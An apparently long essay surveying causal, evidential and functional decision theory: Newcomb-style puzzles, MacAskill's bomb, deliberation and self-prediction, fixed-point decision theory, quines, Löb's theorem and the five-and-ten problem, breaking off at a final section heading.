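A causal theorist can begin with Carl's credences while he is undecided. In *Dicing with death*, Schwarz describes an agent who thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, and so is already 50% confident that he would survive if he stayed and 50% confident that he would survive if he went. Death's appointment is already in the book. Staying would certainly save Carl if the appointment is in Aleppo, and fleeing would certainly save him if it is in Damascus, while the coin would save him only half the time either way. So one of the free options is better than the coin, though Carl doesn't know which. The causal theorist can add that Carl would gladly have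 committed himself to the coin before Death filled in the book.

This is consistent, but less convincing than Carl's defence of taking both boxes. Taking both gets him $1,000 more than he would have had if he had taken one. In Aleppo he has no similar defence, because he knows that staying would have saved his life.

A causal theorist who cares most about Could-Have-Done-Better might therefore let Carl buy the coin. If he knows he has decided on a city, he also knows that the other city would be better, but if he has decided to toss, he doesn't know this about either city. So tossing is the only option he can knowingly choose without violating the principle. But Carl would then have to depart from CDT's formula, which values the coin at $1 less than an arbitrary pick.

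*On Dicing with Death* (Lu 2018) also defends CDT, and observes that Ahmed's case, like many other alleged counterexamples, features an adversary with fantastic predictive power. Intuitions about such an adversary may well be unreliable. But the objection also works with a much weaker predictor. If Death is right only 60% of the time, Carl lives 40% of the time without the coin and 50% of the time with it. That difference is worth $100,000, yet Carl still refuses to pay $1 for the coin, because the values of the two cities still average $499,500.

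### Binding a later self

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz considers it uncontroversial that Carl would gladly sign a contract to take one box if he could do so before the forecast. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne call this kind of commitment *binding*. The agent in effect turns her later self into an automaton that carries out the plan. Schwarz is sympathetic to their view that an ideally rational agent needs this capacity, but he says that a bound agent who takes one box isn't deciding to do so. On his view, although a rational agent can take one box because she bound herself earlier, she can't rationally decide to do so once she is at the boxes.

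Yudkowsky and Soares say that Fiona needs no such capacity, because she can adopt the best predisposition on the spot. *Timeless Decision Theory* also claims that a CDT agent will choose to imitate a timeless one on a large class of problems if she has the option. The agent who reflects at 7 a.m. in Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* shows where this imitation stops.

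Suppose one predictor scanned Carl's brain at 6:55 and another will scan it at 7:05. Each will offer him a pair of boxes tonight. At 7:00 he can rewire himself. Rewiring himself to take one box from the later predictor raises his expected payoff in that game from $11,000 to $990,000. Doing the same for the earlier predictor would only lose him $1,000, since that scan is over. So tonight he takes one box from the later predictor and both from the earlier one, even if the two scans are almost identical.

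Joyce and Burgess can consistently accept that CDT sometimes tells its followers to abandon it, because Carl always asks what his present act would cause. Similarly, a homeowner can have reason to buy fire insurance in the morning and no reason to buy it after her house has burned down, without changing her mind about insurance. Fiona will answer that the fire didn't depend on what the homeowner would later decide, whereas the scan at 6:55 did depend on how Carl would reason. Carl doesn't count that kind of dependence when he decides what to do.

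The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn has suggested that people should bind themselves to one-boxing even if they don't know whether they will ever face a predictor. Schwarz objects with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but a demon has tried to find out what the agent would do in Newcomb's original problem. She puts the million in the opaque box only if she thinks the agent would have taken both. In Newcomb's Revenge, everyone should take both boxes. With a demon who is right 99% of the time, the two dispositions have these values:

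| | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Disposed to take one box in Newcomb's problem | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Disposed to take both in Newcomb's problem | $11,000 | $991,000 |

Someone who will face exactly one of these games does better with the one-boxing disposition only if the probability of facing Newcomb's problem is above about 50.03%. Weatherson (2024) argues more generally in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* that, for almost any two theories, each does better on average than the other in some cases. In his example, which involves several choices, followers of EDT predictably do worse than followers of CDT.

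Newcomb's Revenge is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because it pays people for what they would do in a different problem. Schwarz doesn't see why it is any less fair than the original Newcomb's Problem, since both demons reward a disposition. A reader of his post replied that people constantly judge each other's character to decide whom to trust, and they reward those who won't take advantage of them, while hardly anyone rewards people for being untrustworthy. This is a good reason to become trustworthy, but Carl can accept it too, because it concerns which disposition to acquire.

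### The bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines an agent who has no uncertainty left and will never deal with a predictor again. She is the last person in the universe and must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left contains a bomb that will certainly burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation chose Right. The predictor's failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. The predictor left a note explaining that she had predicted Right.

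Followers of CDT and EDT pay the $100. According to MacAskill, FDT requires the agent to take Left and burn, because if her algorithm returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned it too, and there would have been no bomb. He says this requirement violates Guaranteed Payoffs, the minimal principle that an agent who knows the payoff of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff.

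FDT's recommendation depends on how bad the agent thinks burning to death is. Suppose she would count it as a loss of L dollars, and that the simulation sees the bomb as she does. If she would take Left on seeing the bomb, her expected loss, judged from before the prediction, is L divided by a trillion trillion. If she would take Right, she loses $100. Left is better unless L is more than 100 trillion trillion dollars. An agent who thought no amount of money could compensate her for such a death would take Right even under FDT. But MacAskill could replace the $100 with a serious injury, and FDT would then recommend Left to her too.

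Demski, replying to MacAskill, accepts that the agent should take Left. He judges a choice by its expected utility under the prior probabilities that define the problem, and by that standard Left is nearly certain to save her $100. He compares objecting on the basis of the one case in a trillion trillion to complaining about a good bet after losing it. He also thinks that a decision problem should always include how agents come to be in it, because the chances of getting there are part of the problem. In game-theoretic terms, he wants a plan that is best from the start of the game and does not require it to be best from every later point as well.

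Demski's analogy is weaker than it looks, because a gambler who has lost can't take back her stake, while the agent in front of the bomb hasn't lost anything yet and can still pay $100 to walk away. His best answer is that people who back out of bets whenever they are about to lose can't make such bets. This is true when the other party can refuse the bet, but the agent here is the last person in the universe, so it gives her no reason to let herself burn.

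Another commenter, who is sympathetic to UDT, noted that the case is ambiguous about whether the simulation saw a bomb. If it saw no bomb, it would sensibly have chosen Left, so an agent who does see a bomb knows that the predictor made a mistake, and UDT also recommends Right. If the simulation did see a bomb, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. A selfish agent would reason that her choice only matters to her if she is real, and so would take Right. UDT rules out this selfishness because its utility function covers whole histories of the world and has no marker for "me". The commenter thought this was acceptable in an AI but a possible problem for humans. Someone objected that even a selfish person would have committed to Left before opening her eyes. The commenter answered that she might still say she had made no such commitment, and that it was unclear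 how to reply to her.

### Decisions and dispositions

Schwarz thinks that cases like this arise because FDT doesn't evaluate the act at all. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who threatens to publish something unless the agent pays $1,000. Publication would cost the agent $1,000,000. The blackmailer makes the threat only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Carl pays, though he would have committed himself to refusing beforehand if he could. Fiona refuses if the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from refusers less than 0.1% of the time, because her expected loss from refusing is then less than $1,000.

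Refusing looks good to Fiona because, in the world she imagines, the blackmailer never writes to her, so she has nothing to refuse. Schwarz concludes that FDT's evaluation of refusal depends almost entirely on scenarios in which nobody refuses, so FDT can't be a theory of what would happen if the agent performed the act. He thinks it should openly be a theory of what would be the case if FDT recommended that act. He compares it to Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory", in which an agent also chooses by which dispositions do well.

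He considers the recommendation to refuse insane. If someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, it doesn't matter that people who refuse are rarely blackmailed, because not being blackmailed is no longer an option. He admits that he can't prove this from premises both sides accept.

A reader, dxu, replied that in some problems an agent's counterfactual behaviour matters as much as her actual behaviour. According to dxu, the person holding the letter may be the real agent or only a hypothetical version of her that the blackmailer is considering, and her decision whether to pay determines which she is. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. The argument from dxu is stronger if the blackmailer runs a detailed simulation of the agent, because even Carl may then doubt which one he is. If the blackmailer predicts in some other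 way, dxu's point is only that people who refuse to pay seldom receive letters, which Schwarz had already granted.

Schwarz also argues that FDT doesn't evaluate even the agent's own disposition. In his case Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends having the child, which leaves him worse off than a follower of CDT in the same position. One of Schwarz's readers argued that the story is incoherent if every ancestor reasoned perfectly alike, but Schwarz meant the connection to be only probable. The man already exists, so having the child will only make him miserable, even though Fiona could say that he gets what he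 most values, which is to exist.

MacAskill would evaluate acts and dispositions separately. Under what he calls global CDT, we judge anything, including acts, characters and sets of rules, by whether it has the best expected effects. Defecting against the twin can then be the right act, even though being a cooperative person is the right way to be if others respond to one's character. He denies that this makes anything both rational and irrational, since the cooperative act is irrational but the disposition that produces it is rational to have.

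Demski replies that carefully distinguishing between levels doesn't block the argument for FDT. FDT's defenders hold that the best procedure should follow the best policy, and that the best policy should consist of the best acts. Fiona can therefore call both the cooperative act and the disposition to cooperate right, but she must then also call it right to take Left.

Schwarz suggests getting much of what FDT promises by changing what agents care about instead. A follower of CDT who would rather bring the blackmailer down than pay has good reason to refuse, and blackmailers who know this will leave her alone. If each twin cares as much about the other's prison sentence as about her own, cooperating becomes the dominant act. These agents would still take both boxes from Newcomb's predictor, but Schwarz thinks people practically never meet such a predictor.

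The July 2026 essay that recasts paying Omega as keeping faith with an earlier self comes closer to Schwarz's description. A causal theorist can accept that people value keeping faith, in which case paying may be the best act even for Carl. If Carl doesn't value keeping faith, he will keep his money.

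## Whether a deliberating agent can have beliefs about its own conclusion

When Carl was 90% sure that he would stay in Damascus, fleeing looked better to him, so he lowered the 90%. This procedure uses a probability for the act he is deciding on. Some philosophers hold that an agent cannot have such a probability while she is still deciding, or at least that she has no use for one. Isaac Levi, one of the view's main defenders, summarized it as "deliberation crowds out prediction". The thesis applies only to the choice the agent is currently making, and only until she has made it. Other people can still predict what she will do, and she can predict what she will decide next week.

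### Betting on one's own act

Philosophers often measure a credence by bets. Someone whose credence in rain is 0.7 should pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Spohn argued in 1977 that this method fails for one's own acts. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), argues that it fails because a bettor who controls the outcome looks at her net gain and ignores the odds.

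Suppose a diner values red wine at $10 and white at $8. She can buy a $1 ticket that pays $4 if she orders white. She buys it and orders white, because the $3 she gains is more than the $2 by which she prefers red. She would just as readily buy a $30 ticket that pays $33 on the same condition. If the tickets were bets on rain, the first would be worth buying at any credence above 25% and the second only above about 91%. Her willingness to buy both tickets shows that she would switch to white for $3, but not how likely she thought she was to order it.

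Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), replies that the problem lies in using bets to measure credences. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars for doing so, he would lie awake worrying, and his confidence would drop. The bet would make him less likely to fall asleep, but he was confident before anyone offered it. This seems right. The betting argument shows that one way of measuring a credence fails, but the credence may still exist.

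### Probabilities with nothing to do

Spohn's other argument doesn't depend on bets. To choose well, an agent has to know what would result from each act and how much she would like it. The walker with the umbrella needed a credence in rain, but not in whether she would take the umbrella. In the later *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, Spohn grants that once an agent has found her best option, she can easily predict that she will take it. He leaves this prediction out of the model because it follows from the decision and doesn't help her make it.

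Spohn argues that if an agent's decision model contains no probabilities for the acts she is choosing between, its graph has no arrows leading into them. An observer's graph shows the causes of her act, and the agent's graph is the same except that the arrows into her act are deleted. An act with no causes in the model can be evidence only of its own effects. The contents of Newcomb's opaque box aren't an effect of her choice, so she takes both boxes. Spohn thus reaches CDT from a claim about which probabilities a decision model should contain. He can still consistently advise agents to bind themselves to one-boxing in advance, because a bound agent has no decision left to make at the boxes.

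Hájek answers that several theories do use these probabilities. The usual form of EDT divides by the probability of the act. Under CDT, Carl can't say how likely Death is to be in Damascus without saying how likely he is to be there. And even a credence that plays no role in choosing may reflect real uncertainty. Someone torn between two universities hears that one has raised its offer by $10,000. She hasn't decided yet, but it is natural for her to think she is now more likely to end up there.

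Joyce, who replied to Levi in 2002, accepts more of Spohn's argument than Hájek does. He agrees that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a fallacy. But he sees no need to prevent it by banning agents from assigning probabilities to their own acts, because those probabilities do not affect an act's expected utility. Expected utility depends on how probable each outcome is *if* the agent performs the act, and on his account this does not vary with how likely she is to perform it.

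### Levi's argument from vacuity

Levi's chief argument is that if a deliberating agent had probabilities for her own options, her principles of choice would have nothing to rule out. Suppose she has such probabilities and is certain that she will choose rationally. She then regards only the rational options as possible. But she can deliberate about an option only if she regards it as possible, so every option she is deliberating about already satisfies her principles. Levi therefore denies that she has these probabilities, so that the principles can still rule options out.

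In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi corrects Rabinowicz, saying that neither Levi himself nor Spohn thinks an agent with betting rates for her own options must be incoherent. They claim that such probabilities are not useful in deliberation.

Hájek rejects the argument at several steps. A rational agent need not be certain that she will choose rationally, since she has evidence of her own lapses. Even if she were certain, she might not yet know which option is rational. (Someone adding up a bill can be sure she will write down the correct total before she knows what it is.) Hájek also distinguishes being able to do something from thinking that one might do it. A diner may be certain she won't order a shot of petrol, although nothing prevents her.

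He adds that the thesis would also rule out some credences about things other than the agent's own acts. If she believes that her twin will choose exactly as she does, a credence about the twin's choice would fix one about her own, so the thesis rules out both. With a perfect predictor, she would also have no credence about whether the opaque box is full. This bears on the objection that Fiona should exploit her confidence that the box is full, because on Levi and Spohn's view she has no such confidence while she is deliberating.

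### Liu and Price's defence

In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) defend the thesis that "deliberation annihilates reflexive credences" (DARC, in Hájek's acronym) by making it less strange. Hájek had objected that credences which vanish when deliberation starts and reappear when it ends do not change in the way that Bayesian theory prescribes. Liu and Price reply that any thinker who takes time to update has such gaps. Before lunch, Miss Marple was 75% confident that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and now she is pacing in the garden working out what it means. Her old credence is out of date, and she has not yet formed a new one. An agent deciding what to do is in a similar position regarding her own act.

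This would explain only a gap that faster thinking could close. For a deeper reason, Liu and Price turn to what the philosopher Richard Moran, following Roy Edgley, calls transparency. A person asked whether she believes it is raining normally looks at the sky, not into her own mind. Likewise, a person asked what she is going to do, when the matter is still hers to settle, considers what to do. Liu and Price imagine a guest-house owner who asks a guest both whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order toast today. Until the guest decides, the second question only repeats the first.

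Liu and Price accept that an agent can know what she will do. She learns it by deliberating, and she may have a tentative credence based on tentative deliberation. But they hold that while she is making a choice, she cannot treat herself as a psychologist would and predict that choice from evidence about her character. Joyce represents half-formed intentions as credences and says that these credences give the agent no reason to act, so Liu and Price conclude that he and Levi disagree mainly about words.

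Read this way, the thesis survives Hájek's case of the two universities, because the agent in that case becomes more confident by weighing a new reason. But the thesis now concerns where an agent's credences may come from much more than whether the agent can have them. Whether it excludes an outside forecast depends on what counts as part of the agent. Liu and Price consider a guest whose phone predicts his order while he is deciding. They say the phone is not part of him, even if he carries it everywhere, because it takes no responsibility for his decision.

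### A forecast that the agent can read

In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, Askell considers what happens when an agent sees a forecast of its own action. A machine predicts people's next actions with 99% accuracy. If Bob, a rebel, learns that someone thinks he is at least 50% likely to do something, he doesn't do it, and if the figure is below 50%, he does. The machine predicts Bob well as long as he doesn't see its output. Once the researchers show it to him, any forecast turns out wrong because he acts against it.

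Askell breaks the puzzle into three assumptions that can't all be true. The first is that one process can predict the outcome of any process. The second is that another process always does the opposite of any prediction it receives about its own behaviour. The third is that the second process can use the first as a subroutine. The halting problem in computer science has the same structure, and there people give up the first assumption and accept that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Askell suggests that, similarly, full information about an agent who decides without any randomness will often, but not always, allow a correct prediction of the agent's choice.

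This is weaker than Levi's view, since most agents are not rebels and even Bob is usually predictable. It is also broader, because it applies to both the agent's own predictions and other people's. It also raises a problem for Joyce's view. If Bob enjoys defying expectations, "I'll probably do this, so I won't" is not a fallacy for him, because the expectation affects what he would enjoy. Newcomb's predictor avoids this problem by keeping her forecast in an opaque box.

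### The cosmic ray

Yudkowsky and Soares use an example to show what may go wrong if an agent predicts her act and then conditions on it. She can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her and make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would. If that happens, she will need a $1,000 hospital check-up. Obviously, she should take the $100.

Suppose the chance of a ray is one in a million, and let c be the agent's credence that her reasoning will end in "take $1". She could find herself taking $100 in two ways: her reasoning ended in "take $100" and no ray struck, or it ended in "take $1" and a ray did strike. So for someone who follows EDT,

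P(ray | takes $100) = c × 0.000001 / (c × 0.000001 + (1 − c) × 0.999999)

| Credence that she will decide on $1 | Chance of a ray if she takes $100 | Value of taking $100 | Value of taking $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | $99.999 | $0.999 |
| 99.999% | 9.1% | $9.09 | $1.00 |
| 99.9999999% | 99.9% | −$899 | $1.00 |

In the last row, she thinks a ray is a thousand times more likely than her deciding on $100. Taking $100 would then be almost conclusive evidence of a hospital bill, so she takes $1, as she expected. Her belief is accurate and her reasoning follows EDT's formula, yet she gets $99 less than she could have. The opposite belief also confirms itself, because if she is equally sure that she will take $100, taking $1 would be evidence of a ray, so she takes $100.

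The case also shows that Joyce's washing-out can fail for EDT, because the probability of a ray given that she takes the $100 depends heavily on how likely she thought she was to take it.

Carl avoids the trap by intervening on his act. This leaves the chance of a ray at one in a million whatever he expects to do, so he values the two acts at $99.999 and $0.999. Fiona intervenes on the output of her decision function. The output doesn't affect whether a ray strikes, only what the ray would make her do, and her two values match Carl's to the nearest tenth of a cent. An agent who reasons as Spohn recommends also avoids the trap. Spohn's model leaves out all arrows into the act, including the one from a ray, so taking $100 gives the agent no evidence about rays.

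A defender of EDT may ask how anyone came to be so sure of making a bad choice. With these numbers, EDT recommends the $1 only if the agent's credence that she will decide on $1 is above about 99.9991%, and someone who begins undecided takes the $100. The case is therefore unlikely to arise for human beings, though perhaps less unlikely for a program that can prove facts about its own output. But the objection to EDT doesn't require the case to be common, because a rule is flawed if it turns an absurd expectation into a reason for fulfilling it.

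### Deliberating until the correlation disappears

Evidential theorists have also tried to show that self-knowledge helps. Ellery Eells and Jeffrey argued in the 1980s that whatever makes a rational agent predictable must work through her beliefs and desires, so once she knows these, her act gives her no further evidence about the prediction. This knowledge is called a metatickle, by analogy with a tickle in the finger from which she could tell directly whether the box was full. An EDT agent with a complete metatickle takes both boxes.

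Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, models how she might get there. He sets aside the dispute about self-prediction and assumes that she has probabilities for her acts. His model tracks three quantities as she thinks: her credence that she will take both boxes, the probability a that the million is there if she takes one box, and the probability b that it is there if she takes both. In his starting example a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, so her expected payoff is $900,000 from taking one box and $101,000 from taking both.

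Two rules govern the changes. Under the first, a law of motion from Skyrms, she grows more confident that she will choose whichever act currently has the higher evidential expected utility. Under the second, which Huttegger calls the independence dynamics, a and b move towards each other because, as she learns about her own inclinations, her act provides less new evidence. Once a and b are equal, they stay equal.

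One box is worth a × $1,000,000, and both are worth b × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so everything depends on the gap between a and b:

| Gap between a and b | Better act by EDT's formula | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | One box | $799,000 |
| 0.01 | One box | $9,000 |
| 0.001 | Neither | $0 |
| 0 | Both boxes | $1,000 |

At first she leans towards taking one box. As she does, the gap closes, and once it falls below 0.001 she starts to lean the other way and becomes certain that she will take both. Huttegger shows that this happens from almost any starting point.

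Skyrms had modelled the same idea in the 1980s, but in his version the gap closes only as the agent becomes certain of one act or the other. As she grows surer that she will take one box, the gap shrinks until the two acts are worth the same, and she stops there, almost decided on one box. Huttegger asks why she should stop thinking at that point. While her act is still correlated with the contents of the box, she has more to learn about herself, and if she learns even a little more, taking two boxes will look better.

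The result depends on the assumption that reflection can close the gap almost entirely. With the usual payoffs, a gap of more than a tenth of a percentage point keeps her taking one box. Huttegger accepts that the gap may stay open if the predictor knows something about her that she can't discover by thinking. He says that such an agent doesn't expect to act with "integrity", meaning purely on her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she endorses. Lewis had already objected that decision theory should also advise people who fall short of full self-knowledge. In one version of Huttegger's model, the agent ends up certain that the box is empty whatever she does, so she no longer regards her choice as a sign of its contents, but she gains no money from this change.

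More self-knowledge would not help the agent who is sure she will take $1, either. The ray acts after her beliefs and desires have had their effect, so the better she knows what they will lead her to decide, the more clearly the opposite act would indicate that a ray had struck.

### Deciding by believing

The philosopher David Velleman took nearly the opposite view to Levi's in 1989, regarding an intention as a kind of belief about what one is going to do. Joyce follows him, as Liu and Price note, and describes such beliefs as in a sense self-justifying. If someone's belief that she will get up now causes her to get up, she doesn't need to wait for evidence before adopting it, as she would before believing that it will rain. On this account, reaching a conclusion consists in coming to believe that one will act, so the agent doesn't predict her conclusion first.

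*FixDT*, a forum post by Demski, turns a similar thought into a theory called "fixed-point decision theory". Demski credits the idea mainly to Scott Garrabrant. The agent starts with a function f that maps each credence she might adopt to the probability that would be correct if she adopted it. Her credence must be a fixed point, a value x for which f(x) = x, so that adopting it makes it accurate. Among the fixed points, she must pick the one with the highest expected utility.

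Suppose a robot's motor responds to the robot's credence x that the motor will run, so that the motor's actual chance of running is f(x) = 3x² − 2x³.

| Credence that the motor will run | Chance that it runs, given that credence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 35.2% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% |
| 90% | 97.2% |
| 100% | 100% |

Only credences of 0%, 50% and 100% that the motor will run are accurate if adopted. The two extremes are stable, because a credence near either one produces a chance that is nearer still. 50% is unstable, because the slightest deviation from it grows. The robot can't use evidence to choose among these three fixed points in advance, so it chooses by utility. If a running motor is worth 10 and an idle one 4, the fixed points are worth 4, 7 and 10 respectively. The robot therefore adopts the belief that the motor will run, and it runs. If the payoffs were reversed,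 it would adopt the opposite belief, which would be just as accurate.

The agent facing the cosmic ray also had two possible self-confirming beliefs, but EDT left her with whichever one she started with. If she could have chosen between them, as FixDT prescribes, she would have adopted the belief that she takes $100. Similarly, if each twin believes that the other's chance of cooperating rises and falls with her own, each can choose the fixed point at which both cooperate. Demski thinks this is little better than what EDT already offers.

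Bob has no fixed point, because a credence of 50% or more makes the act certain not to happen and a lower credence makes it certain to happen. FixDT excludes such sudden jumps by requiring f to be continuous, which guarantees at least one fixed point. If Bob's jump were smoothed out, he would settle on a credence near 50% and be about as likely to act as not.

The hard part is learning f, because an agent observes only whether the motor ran, not the chance that it would. Suppose one of her hypotheses wrongly implies that only the bad fixed point exists, and she gives it enough weight to settle there. The false hypothesis and the true one then imply the same forecast, so nothing she sees will discredit the false one. Demski expects that agents can learn stable fixed points but not unstable ones, and he worries that the stable ones may be the bad ones. For example, if a news network's forecasts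 of bank runs cause slightly more runs than it forecasts, honest corrections will steadily raise its figures. A reader saw no great harm in keeping to stable points and sketched how an agent could find out which of two switches it controls.

### What FDT needs

Fiona can remain neutral on whether deliberation excludes prediction. Her formula needs a variable for her output, but not the variable's value or a probability for it, because setting the variable overrides any credence she had about it. Her calculation is therefore the same whether Spohn is right and she has no such credence, or Hájek is right and she is 99.9999999% sure of her conclusion. Like Spohn's agent, she models what she is deciding as having no causes, though she is deciding an output rather than an act.

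The forum post *Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem*, whose author has not followed FDT closely, counts FDT among the theories that use information about one's own future decisions. That is accurate if the information is about what depends on a decision, but not if it is about how likely the decision is. FDT would need some addition for cases where the world responds to what the agent believes, such as Demski's example of the railway platform in *Harry Potter*, which travellers can reach only if they believe they can walk through the wall. Fiona could apply her formula there only by counting that belief among her outputs, and she would then have to check, as FixDT requires, whether the belief would be true once she held it.

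## Whether a program can reason about its own output without error

Fiona's calculation refers to its own result, and self-reference has caused trouble in logic since the ancient paradox of the liar. But if Fiona is a computer program, the reference itself is harmless. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved his second recursion theorem, which guarantees that a program can work with a complete description of itself:

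For every computable function f of two inputs, there is a program p such that p(x) = f(p, x) for every input x.

The first input of f is the text of a program, and the second is whatever else f needs. A programmer can therefore write a procedure that begins "take my own source code", whatever it then does with it.

### A text that contains itself

It is hard to see how a text could contain a complete copy of itself, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. The solution is to use one piece of text twice, as an instruction and as the material to which the instruction applies:

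Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys will reproduce the whole line. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. This one is in the language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template with a gap in it, and the second prints the template with its own text in the gap. The program could instead count the characters in the filled template and return "one box" if the number is even.

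A program that has its own text can't determine its output by running that text, because the copy starts by running another copy, which runs another, and none of them finishes. Kleene's theorem shows that there is a program that runs its own text and returns "one box" if the result is "both boxes" and "both boxes" if the result is "one box". It never returns anything, because any answer would have to differ from itself. So a program that has to choose needs some way of reasoning about its output before computing it.

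### Cutting the output off from its reasons

Drescher's agent, which compared A6 with A7, infers from its supposed choice of A6 that A6 is worth at least 7. But it also knows that A6 is worth 6, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so it could also infer that A6 is worth a million. Nothing in its design prevents this, because it picks whichever action implies the best set of facts, and nobody has specified which facts it should hold fixed while it works out the implications.

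Yudkowsky's remedy blocks the inference by disconnecting the output from the comparison that would have produced it. It also stops the infinite regress he mentions in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, because an agent that stipulates its output does not need to run a copy of itself to learn what the output is.

The remedy requires a graph of what depends on the output. Yudkowsky conceded that finding such graphs is, in general, as hard as building artificial intelligence. A program that can prove theorems seems to need no graph, since it could prove what follows from each output and choose the one with the best consequences.

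### Five dollars or ten

Proofs can mislead such a program even when nobody is predicting it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The agent, A, and its world, U, are both programs, and each can refer to the other's source code.

- **U** returns 10 if A returns 10, and 5 if A returns 5.
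- **A** spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if A returns 5 then U returns x, and if A returns 10 then U returns y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

Suppose A searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can express facts about programs. In these proofs, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false.

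A seems certain to take the $10. Yet if it searches long enough, it always takes the $5, because of this bad statement, B:

B: if A returns 5 then U returns 5, and if A returns 10 then U returns 0.

PA proves B by way of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem applies to any statement P. If PA proves "if P is provable, then P", then PA proves P. In symbols, with □ for "PA proves that":

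□(□P → P) → □P

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves B.
2. A's search is long enough to find the proof. Because 5 is greater than 0, A returns 5.
3. U then returns 5, so the first half of B is true.
4. A does not return 10, so the second half of B has a false "if" clause and is true as well.
5. So if PA proves B, then B is true. Steps 1 to 4 use only the texts of A and U, so PA can prove this too.
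6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.
7. A finds the proof and takes the $5.

Step 6 rests on the trick behind the quine. Logicians can construct a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then B". Suppose L is provable. The proof can be checked in PA, so PA also proves that L is provable, and from this and L it proves B. By step 5, B is then true. This reasoning shows that if L is provable, then B, which is what L states, so PA proves L. PA then also proves that L is provable, and B follows. The argument relies on three simple properties of provability, which Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* lists as the derivability conditions.

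A never believes anything false. B is true because A does not take the $10, and a conditional with a false "if" clause is always true. A's only mistake is to treat that conditional as information about what would happen if it took the $10. The agent who was sure she would take $1 because of a cosmic ray had a similar self-confirming belief, but she held it with some uncertainty, while A has a proof. Thinking longer won't help A, because the proof will still be valid.

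People don't seem to get stuck like this. Demski and Garrabrant note that someone who knows she will take the $10 may imagine something absurd about taking the $5, such as that she would do it only if she had gone blind. This doesn't affect her choice, because she still sees that the $5 is worse. A has an equally absurd idea about the bill it should take, and so never takes it.

An agent can reach the same result without A's rule of returning 5 when it finds a suitable proof and 10 by default. Suppose an even-handed agent looks for any proof of what the two acts yield, starting with the shortest, and then takes the better act. In this simple world it would take the $10, because the genuine proof is short. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows that this can easily change. If the world program performs a long calculation before it pays out the 10, the genuine proof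 has to follow the calculation and becomes longer. The spurious proof can ignore that branch, so it stays about the same length and the agent may find it first.

The post also describes an agent that receives a proof from outside, checks that it is valid and acts on it. A malicious supplier can use Löb's theorem to produce a valid proof that makes the agent accept 5 when it could have had 10. The same problem affects Dai's updateless theory, which relies on an unspecified "mathematical intuition" module to work out consequences. Even if the module produces only valid arguments, they can lead an agent to almost any act.

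Löb's original theorem concerns proofs of any length, while real programs can search only a limited number of proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited resources, so this limit offers programs little protection.

### Playing chicken

Around 2011, forum writers found a way to block the spurious proof. They were working on proof-based UDT, a version of updateless decision theory in which proofs replace Dai's mathematical intuition. In its simplest form, the agent can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether PA proves a given statement. It follows two rules:

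1. If PA proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, find for each action the payoff that PA proves it would yield, and take the action with the highest payoff.

Rule 1 is called the chicken rule because the agent in effect dares anyone to prove what it won't do. If PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, it never proves that the agent won't take an action. The agent would respond to such a proof by taking the action, which would make the proven statement false.

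In the five-and-ten problem, the chicken rule breaks the argument at step 2. Suppose again that PA proves B. PA also proves, from U's text, that U returns 10 if A returns 10. U can't return both 0 and 10, so PA proves that A does not return 10. The rule then makes A return 10, so B is false. B would therefore no longer be true if PA proved it, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

By the same reasoning, the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the world program runs the agent to decide whether to fill the opaque box. PA can prove from the world program's source code alone that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. If PA also proved that taking one box yields, say, $42, it would have proved that the agent doesn't take one box. The chicken rule would then make the agent take one box, and PA would be unsound. So PA proves only the correct payoffs, and the agent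 takes one box without needing a causal graph.

This result depends on the oracle, on the soundness of PA, and on a world whose text determines a single payoff for each action. The rule is also odd because it makes the agent deliberately undermine its own self-knowledge. An agent that could rewrite its code might see no reason to keep the rule.

### The troll under the bridge

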